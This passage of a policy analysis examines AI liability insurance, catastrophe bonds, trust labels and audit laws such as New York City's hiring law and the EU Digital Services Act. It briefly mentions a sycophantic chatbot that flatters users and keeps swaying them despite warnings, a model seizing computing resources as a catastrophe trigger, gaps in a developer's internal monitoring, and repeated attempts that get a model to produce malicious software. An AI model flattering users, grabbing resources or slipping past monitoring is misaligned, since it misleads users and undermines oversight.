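Even where liability is clear, an insurer can reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place during an attack, because victims could use the record in court. A written audit of an AI developer creates the same risk, because a strict auditor who finds a serious weakness gives the developer a chance to fix it but also produces evidence that the developer knew about it. An insurer may therefore prefer a thorough inspection with very few notes, which would be useless to the public.

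Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, accepts this problem. He proposes mandatory disclosure and strict liability for catastrophes, so that insurers would gain less from hiding evidence of fault. He cites workplace insurance in the United States, where states made employers liable for injuries regardless of fault in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers helped, though the figure does not separate their work from other changes in factories.

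### What cyber insurance showed

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials and companies expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked and offer lower premiums to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the market grew but insurers mostly failed to do this.

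Insurers had poor data on cyberattacks because victims did not have to report most kinds, and old data became less useful as attackers changed their methods. A questionnaire could show that a company used multi-factor authentication, but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. The Travelers policy that ended in court had a similar flaw. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same as one that didn't.

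In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble, because developers' failures often stay secret and the technology changes quickly.

Trout begins his reply with insurers' profits. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that goes to pay claims, and insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 percent. American cyber insurers' ratio was only 32.4 percent in 2017, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that year together cost insurers about $3 billion. He blames the later surge largely on the pandemic, when people began working from home on poorly protected systems. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, which would make his explanation incomplete.

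A good loss ratio shows only that an insurer charged its customers enough in total. Trout acknowledges that an insurer can achieve one without being able to tell careful customers from careless ones. Cyber insurers also kept their losses down by excluding many catastrophes. They could therefore be consistently profitable while doing little to make their customers safer, which undermines the premise that an insurer must judge each customer accurately to make money.

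Trout has two better replies. The first is that insurers have begun scanning clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form, and now widely require multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. The second is that even a crude premium rises as a company grows, so it can discourage reckless expansion even if it doesn't reward precautions. An AI developer might then pay more to deploy a model to more people, but the higher premium would not by itself give the developer a reason to test the model first.

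### Pricing rare disasters

Cyber insurers had many claims to study, but an insurer can learn much less from a single developer's rare disasters. In the invented example, a developer with the control has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without the $1 billion loss, and one without it has a 66 percent chance. An insurer that saw ten years without that loss would therefore learn very little about whether the developer had the control.

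*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the American research institute CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three and was under strain on five more. CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic failure, since insurers cannot confirm which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist. Insurers therefore need reliable audits before they can price AI well. The case for insurance is partly circular, because it relies on insurers to produce those audits.

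Weil and Trout both answer that insurers have covered new risks without a history of losses, including satellites before many had failed and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge extra for uncertainty and reduce the price when a developer provides better evidence. Trout adds that attacking a live AI system to find its weaknesses is cheap compared with testing a reactor to destruction. These tests can show that an attack is possible, but they provide much less evidence of how often someone will try it or how much damage it would cause.

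Nuclear power is Trout's best precedent. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act required reactor operators to carry insurance, made clear who would pay after an accident, and provided government support for losses beyond the private cover. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. It adjusts each plant's premium according to a safety rating, which correlates with the federal nuclear regulator's reports and with the industry's own mostly private safety index.

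The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The government's latest study at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than unusually well informed, though for safety it was better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

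The comparison between nuclear power and AI has limits. A reactor stays in one place for decades, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Federal officials also inspect reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's improved safety record was due to insurers. The insurers' pool also has not substantially raised its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, since 1957.

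Insurers do worst with risks they have not thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but insurers that covered business interruption took heavy losses from lockdowns they had not foreseen. Trout recommends making AI insurers work through possible catastrophes in advance, so that they at least know what they might have to pay for.

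### Whether insurers can make developers act

An insurer that understands a risk still has to change what its client does. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the classic case that insurers can do this, sometimes better than governments. They point out that an insurer benefits from any accident its client avoids after buying a policy.

The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of a longer article, gives many examples of insurers trying to reduce losses. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how landfills are built. Car insurers have often taken 20 percent off the premium for a device that helps police find a stolen car, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

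Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that such examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Insurance makes people less careful, and most of insurers' safety work only partly offsets that effect. Showing that insurance reduces harm would require comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Competition further weakens insurers' efforts. If one insurer spends money to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium the next year without having paid for the improvement.

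The studies Trout collects support each side in different circumstances. One found that drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer still. Another found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless or helped only a little, while insurance against major pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced it.

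An insurer has the most power over clients that can't do without its cover. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts from large companies, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. All three had ties to AIUC, which gave them an interest in the argument, but it is sensible as applied to small vendors.

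The argument that an insurer's stake makes an audit stricter fits frontier developers poorly. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims because they cannot buy enough cover, and that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. The largest technology companies can also use a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. The parent bears the captive's losses and the captive's managers answer to the parent, so a captive provides no independent check. A law that made insurance compulsory but accepted captives would change little for the biggest developers.

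### Trout's conditions

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain when insurance reduces harm and when it increases it. He first asks whether companies already take too little care, because insurance cannot improve the behavior of companies that take the right amount. He thinks frontier developers take too little because they are racing for customers, share the benefits of safety research with competitors that did not pay for it, and could not pay for the damage from the worst disasters. He then asks whether insurers have enough reason and ability to correct this.

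| Condition that favours lower harm | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Probably true for catastrophes |
| Insurers deal with a few large clients, which they can inspect closely | True |
| Policies have high limits and include catastrophes | False; limits are low and many policies exclude them |
| The law says clearly who pays, preferably without proof of fault | False; courts are still deciding |
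| A specialist insurer covers the risk, preferably one its clients own | Partly true; specialists exist, but mainly for AI agents |
| Few insurers compete, so the one that funds safety research keeps the benefit | Mostly false |

Trout uses these conditions to compare two kinds of compulsory insurance. One would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price, wait for claims before learning much about the risk, and exclude disasters if the law let them. He expects little or no benefit from this kind.

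The version he prefers would apply only to a few frontier developers and specific catastrophes, with coverage limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. It would ban captives and accept only financially strong insurers. In the invented example, a $2 billion limit would cover the whole loss, so the safety control would save the insurer the full $20 million a year.

Trout's ideal insurer is a mutual, which its customers own. If five developers owned one equally, a $1 billion claim against any of them would cost each about $200 million, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected properly. Nuclear operators have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the industry's own safety institute. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how, after a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute got two of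 the utility's top executives dismissed by sharing those warnings with its board and the federal regulator.

AI developers would probably find such an arrangement harder to accept, since they would have to reveal their secrets to an insurer partly owned by their closest rivals. Developers might also agree among themselves to keep the rules easy. Trout notes a related danger if developers are liable only for carelessness. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with common practice in its industry, so a single insurer for the whole industry could limit its claims by keeping common practice lax. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because every accident would cost the insurer money.

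### Who would provide the money

Compulsory insurance does not help if nobody will sell it. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of about 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. He expects most to refuse to cover more than roughly $500 million. If the developers did not form a mutual insurer, he would have the government make insurers pool the risk, as nuclear insurers do.

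Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about the supply of insurance. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, because many existing policies already cover it without mentioning it, and because American cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business. Abraham also doubts that insurers make their customers safer, which is compatible with this prediction because the cyber market grew large without doing much for security.

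No private market could cover the worst losses. Both Weil and Trout cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Weil suggests that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe, every frontier developer should pay part of the damages, as American reactor operators do after a large nuclear accident. The government could cover losses above that, though a free government guarantee would also create moral hazard.

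Catastrophe bonds could raise money from investors instead of insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting the bonds that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment from the developer. If a defined AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

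The proposal sets the developer's yearly payment as a share of the fund:

yearly payment = expected loss + (expected loss × a multiple for uncertainty)

It assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a multiple of four to six, which gives a payment of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover about $350 million to $500 million.

In the invented example, adding a $500 million bond to the $50 million policy would raise the cover to $550 million, and the control would save the insurer and the investors a combined $11 million a year. The developer could gain far more, because with a multiple of five, its yearly payment on the bond would fall from $120 million to $60 million if the investors believed the control worked. A developer would be unlikely to volunteer to pay $120 million a year for $500 million of cover, so the law would probably have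 to require a bond this expensive.

Investors may be reluctant too. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster could cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying as soon as a model did something measurable, such as seizing computing resources above a set amount, would be faster but might not cover the disaster that happened. A bond that paid out when losses across the whole industry passed a threshold would avoid arguments about blame, but everyone would bear part of the cost of one developer's carelessness.

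Bond investors would rely on a proposed "Catastrophic Risk Index" rather than inspect developers themselves. The index would score each developer's safety practices, much as credit ratings score borrowers. If the scores were too generous, the investors would lose money but the index's compilers would not. Unless investors chose and paid the compilers, the bonds could recreate the conflict of interest that Weil wants insurance to remove.

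## Whether disclosure and audits earn trust

Bond investors who rely on a safety index, insurers who rely on AIUC's tests and customers who rely on a system card all have to decide how much to trust a check they cannot repeat.

### Trust and warranted trust

People trust a developer when they rely on it or its products. Their trust is warranted when they rely on it to the degree its conduct justifies, so a report can raise trust without making it more warranted.

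Suppose again that the developer's model refuses 99 percent of requests for malicious software, but a criminal who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of success. A bank's security chief initially guesses that this chance is 60 percent. She then reads a report that gives the 99 percent figure without mentioning repeated attempts, and she lowers her guess to 1 percent. The report has made her trust the model more when she should trust it slightly less. If it had also given the figure for 100 attempts, she would have raised her guess to 63 percent.

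Too little trust is also a mistake. A hospital that rejects a reliable diagnostic tool misses whatever the tool would have caught, so a good report should sometimes make people rely on a product more.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing information can't by itself produce well-calibrated trust in frontier developers. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) add in *Don’t Trust the Process* that competition may tempt developers to misstate how well their systems perform.

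To test whether a label or report makes trust more warranted, researchers also have to vary the quality of the product and see whether people rely more on the better one. Most experiments on AI labels vary only the label, so they can show whether it raises trust but not whether the added trust is warranted.

### Experiments with certification labels

An early test, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. Participants were then told about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label that companies earn by passing an audit, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label. Average trust rose from 49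 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

The survey had no comparison group. The same people gave both ratings, and some may have raised their second rating because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to some participants and not to others. In three experiments, the label raised people's trust in imaginary AI systems and their stated intention to use them. The effect was much smaller in the third experiment, which had a broadly representative British sample, than in the second, which recruited people through social media and direct messages. The British result is probably the better guide.

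However, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Explained or Certified?*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, describes an experiment in which an unfamiliar seal did not increase trust in an AI that recommends breakfasts.

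But a familiar certifier may not be enough to earn trust either. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much an automated financial adviser should invest. Some read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, had certified the adviser, some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would work correctly, and the rest received no assurance. The average investment was about €54,000 with the TÜV certificate, €56,000 with the proof and €52,000 with no assurance, differences small enough to be due to chance. The researchers point to a higher median with the proof, €65,000 against €50,000, but that gap was not statistically significant either.

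The results may be mixed because labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy and do little for systems that seem very good or very bad, an explanation described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025). The wording of the labels may also matter. In De Almeida's third experiment, participants read that a panel of experts had verified the AI against criteria from a European Commission expert group. Tausch's participants read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. The experiments differed in other ways, but Tausch's participants may have taken that caveat seriously, in which case the lack of an effect was a sensible response to a label that stated its limits.

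Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a three-level traffic-light label on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. People trusted products more when the label showed a higher level. They rated products without a label about the same as those with the middle level.

A developer that expects a red-light rating does better by staying out of a voluntary scheme, because customers will assume it is average. De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one, but they had told participants that it had no label. A rule requiring companies to disclose that they have not been audited could have a similar effect.

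| Study | People | Product | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | AI for hiring, diagnosis, music and other uses | Up 9 points out of 100 for high stakes, 7 for low stakes |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | 232 | AI that screens job applicants | Up 1.5 to 2.6 points on a seven-point scale |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 | AI for job applications or music | Up about 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale |
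| Tausch and colleagues | 520, including a group with a human adviser | Automated financial adviser | None detected |
| OwnYourAI | 436 | AI that recommends breakfasts | None detected |
| Pfeuffer | 100 | Smart fridges and voice assistants | Higher with higher levels |

### What people say and what they do

When researchers ask people, most say they want independent checks. In the survey by Scharowski and colleagues, 81 percent preferred an AI with a label, and 71 percent said they would be more likely to accept its decision, but only 55 percent thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Interviewees in the same study wanted the auditor to have no financial ties to the company. In interviews summarised by OwnYourAI, experts and lay users agreed that high-risk AI needs mandatory certification, tests in real conditions and frequent checks.

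Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing one. Yet in their own experiment, certification had no detectable effect on how much imaginary money people handed over.

Disclosure can also change what people think of an AI system without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users and agree with them. A warning slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals (by 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11), but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A developer that discloses a weakness in a system card may therefore inform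 users but do little to protect them from it.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring warranted trust, because its participants could choose from both good and bad AI systems. In each round, they could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Some participants knew nothing about the systems, some saw how accurate each one was, and some saw both its accuracy and a score for the quality of its data, which indicated how well it would handle new cases.

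Without any information, people used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were. Seeing an accuracy score helped them avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in their number, though it helped less when bad systems dominated the market. People did not hand over more decisions than before, but they chose better systems, so their trust became more warranted without increasing.

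Even with full information, people did not make the best choices. Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems but gave only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. On average they did about 20 percent worse than if they had handed over every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike the risk, which better disclosure would not change.

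The scores in this experiment were also accurate, comparable and on the screen when participants chose, and a developer's report may have none of these advantages.

None of these experiments showed people a frontier developer's system card, an Illinois-style audit report or one of METR's reviews. Researchers could test such documents directly by giving business buyers the real reports on several models, asking them to predict how often each model would fail at a task, and comparing their predictions with the results. Some buyers would get the developer's report alone and others would also get an outside review. If the second group trusted the models more but predicted no better, the review would have raised trust without making it more justified.

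### The expectation gap

Accountants have long known that readers expect more assurance from an audit than it provides, and they call the difference the expectation gap. A clean financial audit means the auditor has reasonable grounds to believe the accounts contain no serious misstatement. Some investors also take it as a guarantee that the company is well run, free of fraud and likely to survive the year.

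In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the expectations that auditors fail to meet into unreasonable and reasonable ones. Auditors fail to meet reasonable expectations either because the standards do not require the work or because they do the required work badly. Customers who think an Illinois audit proves that a model cannot cause a catastrophe have an unreasonable expectation, since no auditor could prove that. They might also think the auditor checked whether the developer had reported its safety incidents, which is a reasonable expectation, but the law does not require that check. A clearer explanation of the audit would correct both beliefs, but only a change in the law would give customers the incident check.

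Seals create the same problem. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal from accountants that vouched for an online shop's business practices and security. Shoppers took it as a sign that the shop's products were good.

Something similar may have happened in the Swiss survey. The Digital Trust Label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" includes keeping the service running, but some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed complained that the label left out how often the AI is right. One suggested adding a criterion for whether an AI is right 99 percent of the time or only 80. Some warned that the label could lead to "blind trust". Yet the label raised trust most for uses such as diagnosis and hiring, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

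### When a certified system fails

An expectation gap can stay hidden until something goes wrong. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people with a certified system rated their trust in it at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 among those with an uncertified one, and they were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how well the AI had performed. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and that disappointment reduced their trust.

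The certificate also made people with an unreliable system more likely to follow its advice when that advice was correct. A certificate can thus improve some decisions and still lead to greater disappointment later.

Tausch and colleagues looked for the same backlash and did not clearly find it. They told half of their participants that the adviser had gained 10 percent a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3 percent a year. Trust differed between the two halves by 1.25 standard deviations, although the researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible. This one result, which could have been partly luck, affected trust far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof did. Users of a frontier model may likewise judge it by a few good months, which are poor evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

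These experiments did not test whether distrust spreads to other companies. That is plausible, but the classic evidence from auditing is contested. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, admitted in January 2002 that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the following days, apparently because investors began to doubt those audits too. In 2008 Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree disputed this explanation and attributed the fall largely to other news at the time.

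The danger could be greater in AI because there are so few auditors. If one firm audited three leading developers and missed a serious problem at one of them, customers would have good reason to doubt its reports on the other two. They might also doubt a fourth developer with a better auditor, just as Chinese shoppers came to distrust milk from companies that had not contaminated theirs.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. Such a body would help customers tell whether a problem is limited to one auditor or affects the whole profession. It could also make auditors' seals more effective, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal raised trust only among people who trusted its issuer.

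### Assurance levels and plain summaries

Stating an assurance level could narrow the expectation gap by showing how much work went into an audit's conclusion. Pfeuffer's experiment is encouraging because people could clearly tell three levels apart. Those who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the difference between high and low levels.

However, Pfeuffer's levels rated the product, while an AI Assurance Level rates the audit. If a company put "AAL-3" on its website in green, many customers would probably think its model was safer than one with an AAL-1 audit. These experiments did not test whether readers can tell the two kinds of rating apart. A careful summary would state the audit's finding first and then how sure the auditor is of it.

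A longer label can raise trust without helping people judge the system. De Almeida and colleagues compared a simple label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust further, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, though it gave no information about how well the system met any of the principles. In the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, people who read about the mathematical proof felt they understood the adviser better, even though the researchers had not explained the proof in any detail.

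Short terms can also mislead. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 understood "security" roughly as the label defined it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. If a developer summarises its audit as "robust safeguards", readers have to supply their own definition.

Erlei and colleagues' results suggest that a summary should give a few facts that help readers choose. For a model that refuses 99 percent of malicious requests, those facts could be the version tested, the attack success rate after 100 attempts, and the most important thing the auditor did not examine. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. This would make companies easier to compare. Illinois does not require a standard structure for the developer's summary.

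### How buyers use certificates

Business buyers could do better than the public did in these experiments, because they can hire experts and demand documents before signing a contract. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers might make more use of a mathematical proof than consumers do, but have not tested this.

Most of the public evidence on buyers is advice or comes from companies that sell certificates. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser writes that a vendor's clearest reason to seek the certificate would be that buyers ask for it, but he does not say how many do. He advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind AIUC-1's safety and society requirements and check whether the vendor also holds ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI.

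Buyers who check only that a vendor is certified, instead of using the certificate as a starting point for questions, give vendors a reason to look for the quickest auditor and the narrowest scope. Without data on actual purchases, nobody can say which approach is more common, or how often a critical report has led a vendor to lose a sale.

Governments could have more influence because they buy on a large scale and can publish their conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require frontier AI audits in public purchasing, with the strictest terms for health and defence, and explicit insurance cover for AI risks in government contracts. These conditions would need to be specific. If a health ministry asked only for "an independent audit", a supplier could offer a one-week review of an older model. The ministry would get evidence it could use if it required an AAL-2 audit of the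 version it was buying, with the failure rates and the auditor's name.

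## Whether disclosure and audits reduce harm

Even an excellent audit report helps a health ministry protect patients only if the ministry uses it to reject a dangerous model or make the supplier fix the model.

### From publication to less harm

For disclosure to reduce harm, a developer or auditor must first publish accurate information. Someone must then understand it and act on it, perhaps by changing supplier, suing or alerting a regulator. Finally, the developer must change its model or practices in a way that leads to fewer people getting hurt.

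The process can easily fail because each step depends on the one before. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of working, disclosure would reduce harm only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

A developer may fix a fault before anyone publishes a report on it, as some did when government testers found problems before a release. A report may therefore have done some good even if hardly anyone reads it.

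Most research covers only part of the process. The experiments on trust tested whether people understood a label or score and, in one artificial market, whether they acted on it. Information can also reach people who have a reason to act on it and still change little, as in cyber insurance, where for years most insurers did not reward their more careful clients.

### Face-analysis products

The best-known evidence from AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 study that tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, and showed that their programs made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on other people.

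Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' programs in August 2018 with the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first test. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. These programs misclassified 31 percent and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the companies named in Gender Shades to improve. The evidence is weaker without earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have improved from a worse starting point.

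The study gives good evidence that companies changed their products, but it did not measure harm. The named companies knew which photographs the researchers used, so their programs may have improved more on those photographs than on others. A more accurate program can also do more harm if its accuracy leads police forces to use face analysis more widely.

Gender Shades needed no inside access, because anyone with the photographs could count the facial-analysis systems' mistakes. But many important faults at a frontier AI developer can't be seen from outside. In 2026 an external test found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company now monitors more of its training runs.

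### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that rely on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid unfair employers, which would lead employers to demand fairer tools.

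The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

impact ratio for women = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, change nothing, and still comply.

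Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Those who failed to find a document had typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages. None of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

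These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, for instance by producing a score that outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no duty under it, a situation the researchers named "null compliance".

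The published results also look too good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8 without explaining why.

An employer has a motive to hide a bad result. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, for not publishing it, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger federal discrimination case. An audit law can therefore discourage employers from publishing the results that would be most useful to the public.

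Gerchick and colleagues later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many of the audits lacked data on applicants who had not stated their sex or race, which can greatly change the result. If another 50 women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and none had advanced, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, or 27 percent, and the impact ratio would be 0.53. The researchers found that missing data like this could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

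Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to check whether a tool became fairer. A more basic problem is that hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role, according to a Stanford study reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City officials reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem. New York State's Comptroller, who inspects public bodies' work, examined the same audits and identified at least 17. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. The city agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

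Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a city agency with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. More inspections will probably lead to more published audits, but that alone would not make hiring fairer.

The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, and one employer in the student survey had stopped using them only for jobs in New York. Applicants benefit if the recruiters who replace the software are less biased than it was. Nobody has to publish recruiters' selection rates, so the researchers could not say whether the law had reduced or increased discrimination.

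### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act resembles Illinois's SB 315 more closely. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act. They must also publish the auditor's report. Nineteen services did so in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

The second round looks better than the first. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts auditors' opinions on each separate duty in the Act:

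| Opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* uses the same figures as evidence of "measurable improvements in compliance". KPMG is one of the main firms that do these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

The comparison also includes four services that were new in 2025, so the two columns do not describe the same group. The shares add up to 100 percent in both years, so they apparently leave out duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors gave 11 negative opinions out of 100 in the first year and declined to judge five of those 11 matters in the second, the negative share would fall from 11 percent to about 6 percent (6 out of 95), even if the platforms had not changed.

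*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how the social network X responded to a critical audit. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on its compliance with duties to assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to public health or political debate. For example, X said it had assessed risks from its use of data but failed to give FTI the document. X rejected FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating the same matters and might disagree with FTI. It then hired a different auditor, BDO.

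BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to give opinions on matters the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. BDO followed this advice. KPMG found that X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because so many investigations were still open.

X could lawfully change auditors, and some European audit rules require companies to do so regularly. But a reader who compared only the audit opinions on each duty would think X had fixed the problems. Illinois developers will also be free to replace an auditor that criticizes them.

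Most auditors in the first round were less critical than FTI. Three large accounting firms did 17 of the 19 audits, and Albert found that on risks to society they mainly checked whether a platform had the right procedures and paperwork. The Act requires a risk assessment before a platform launches a feature that could have a critical effect, for example. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer rules about when to do one, but did not say whether a particular launch should have had one. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for compliance themselves.

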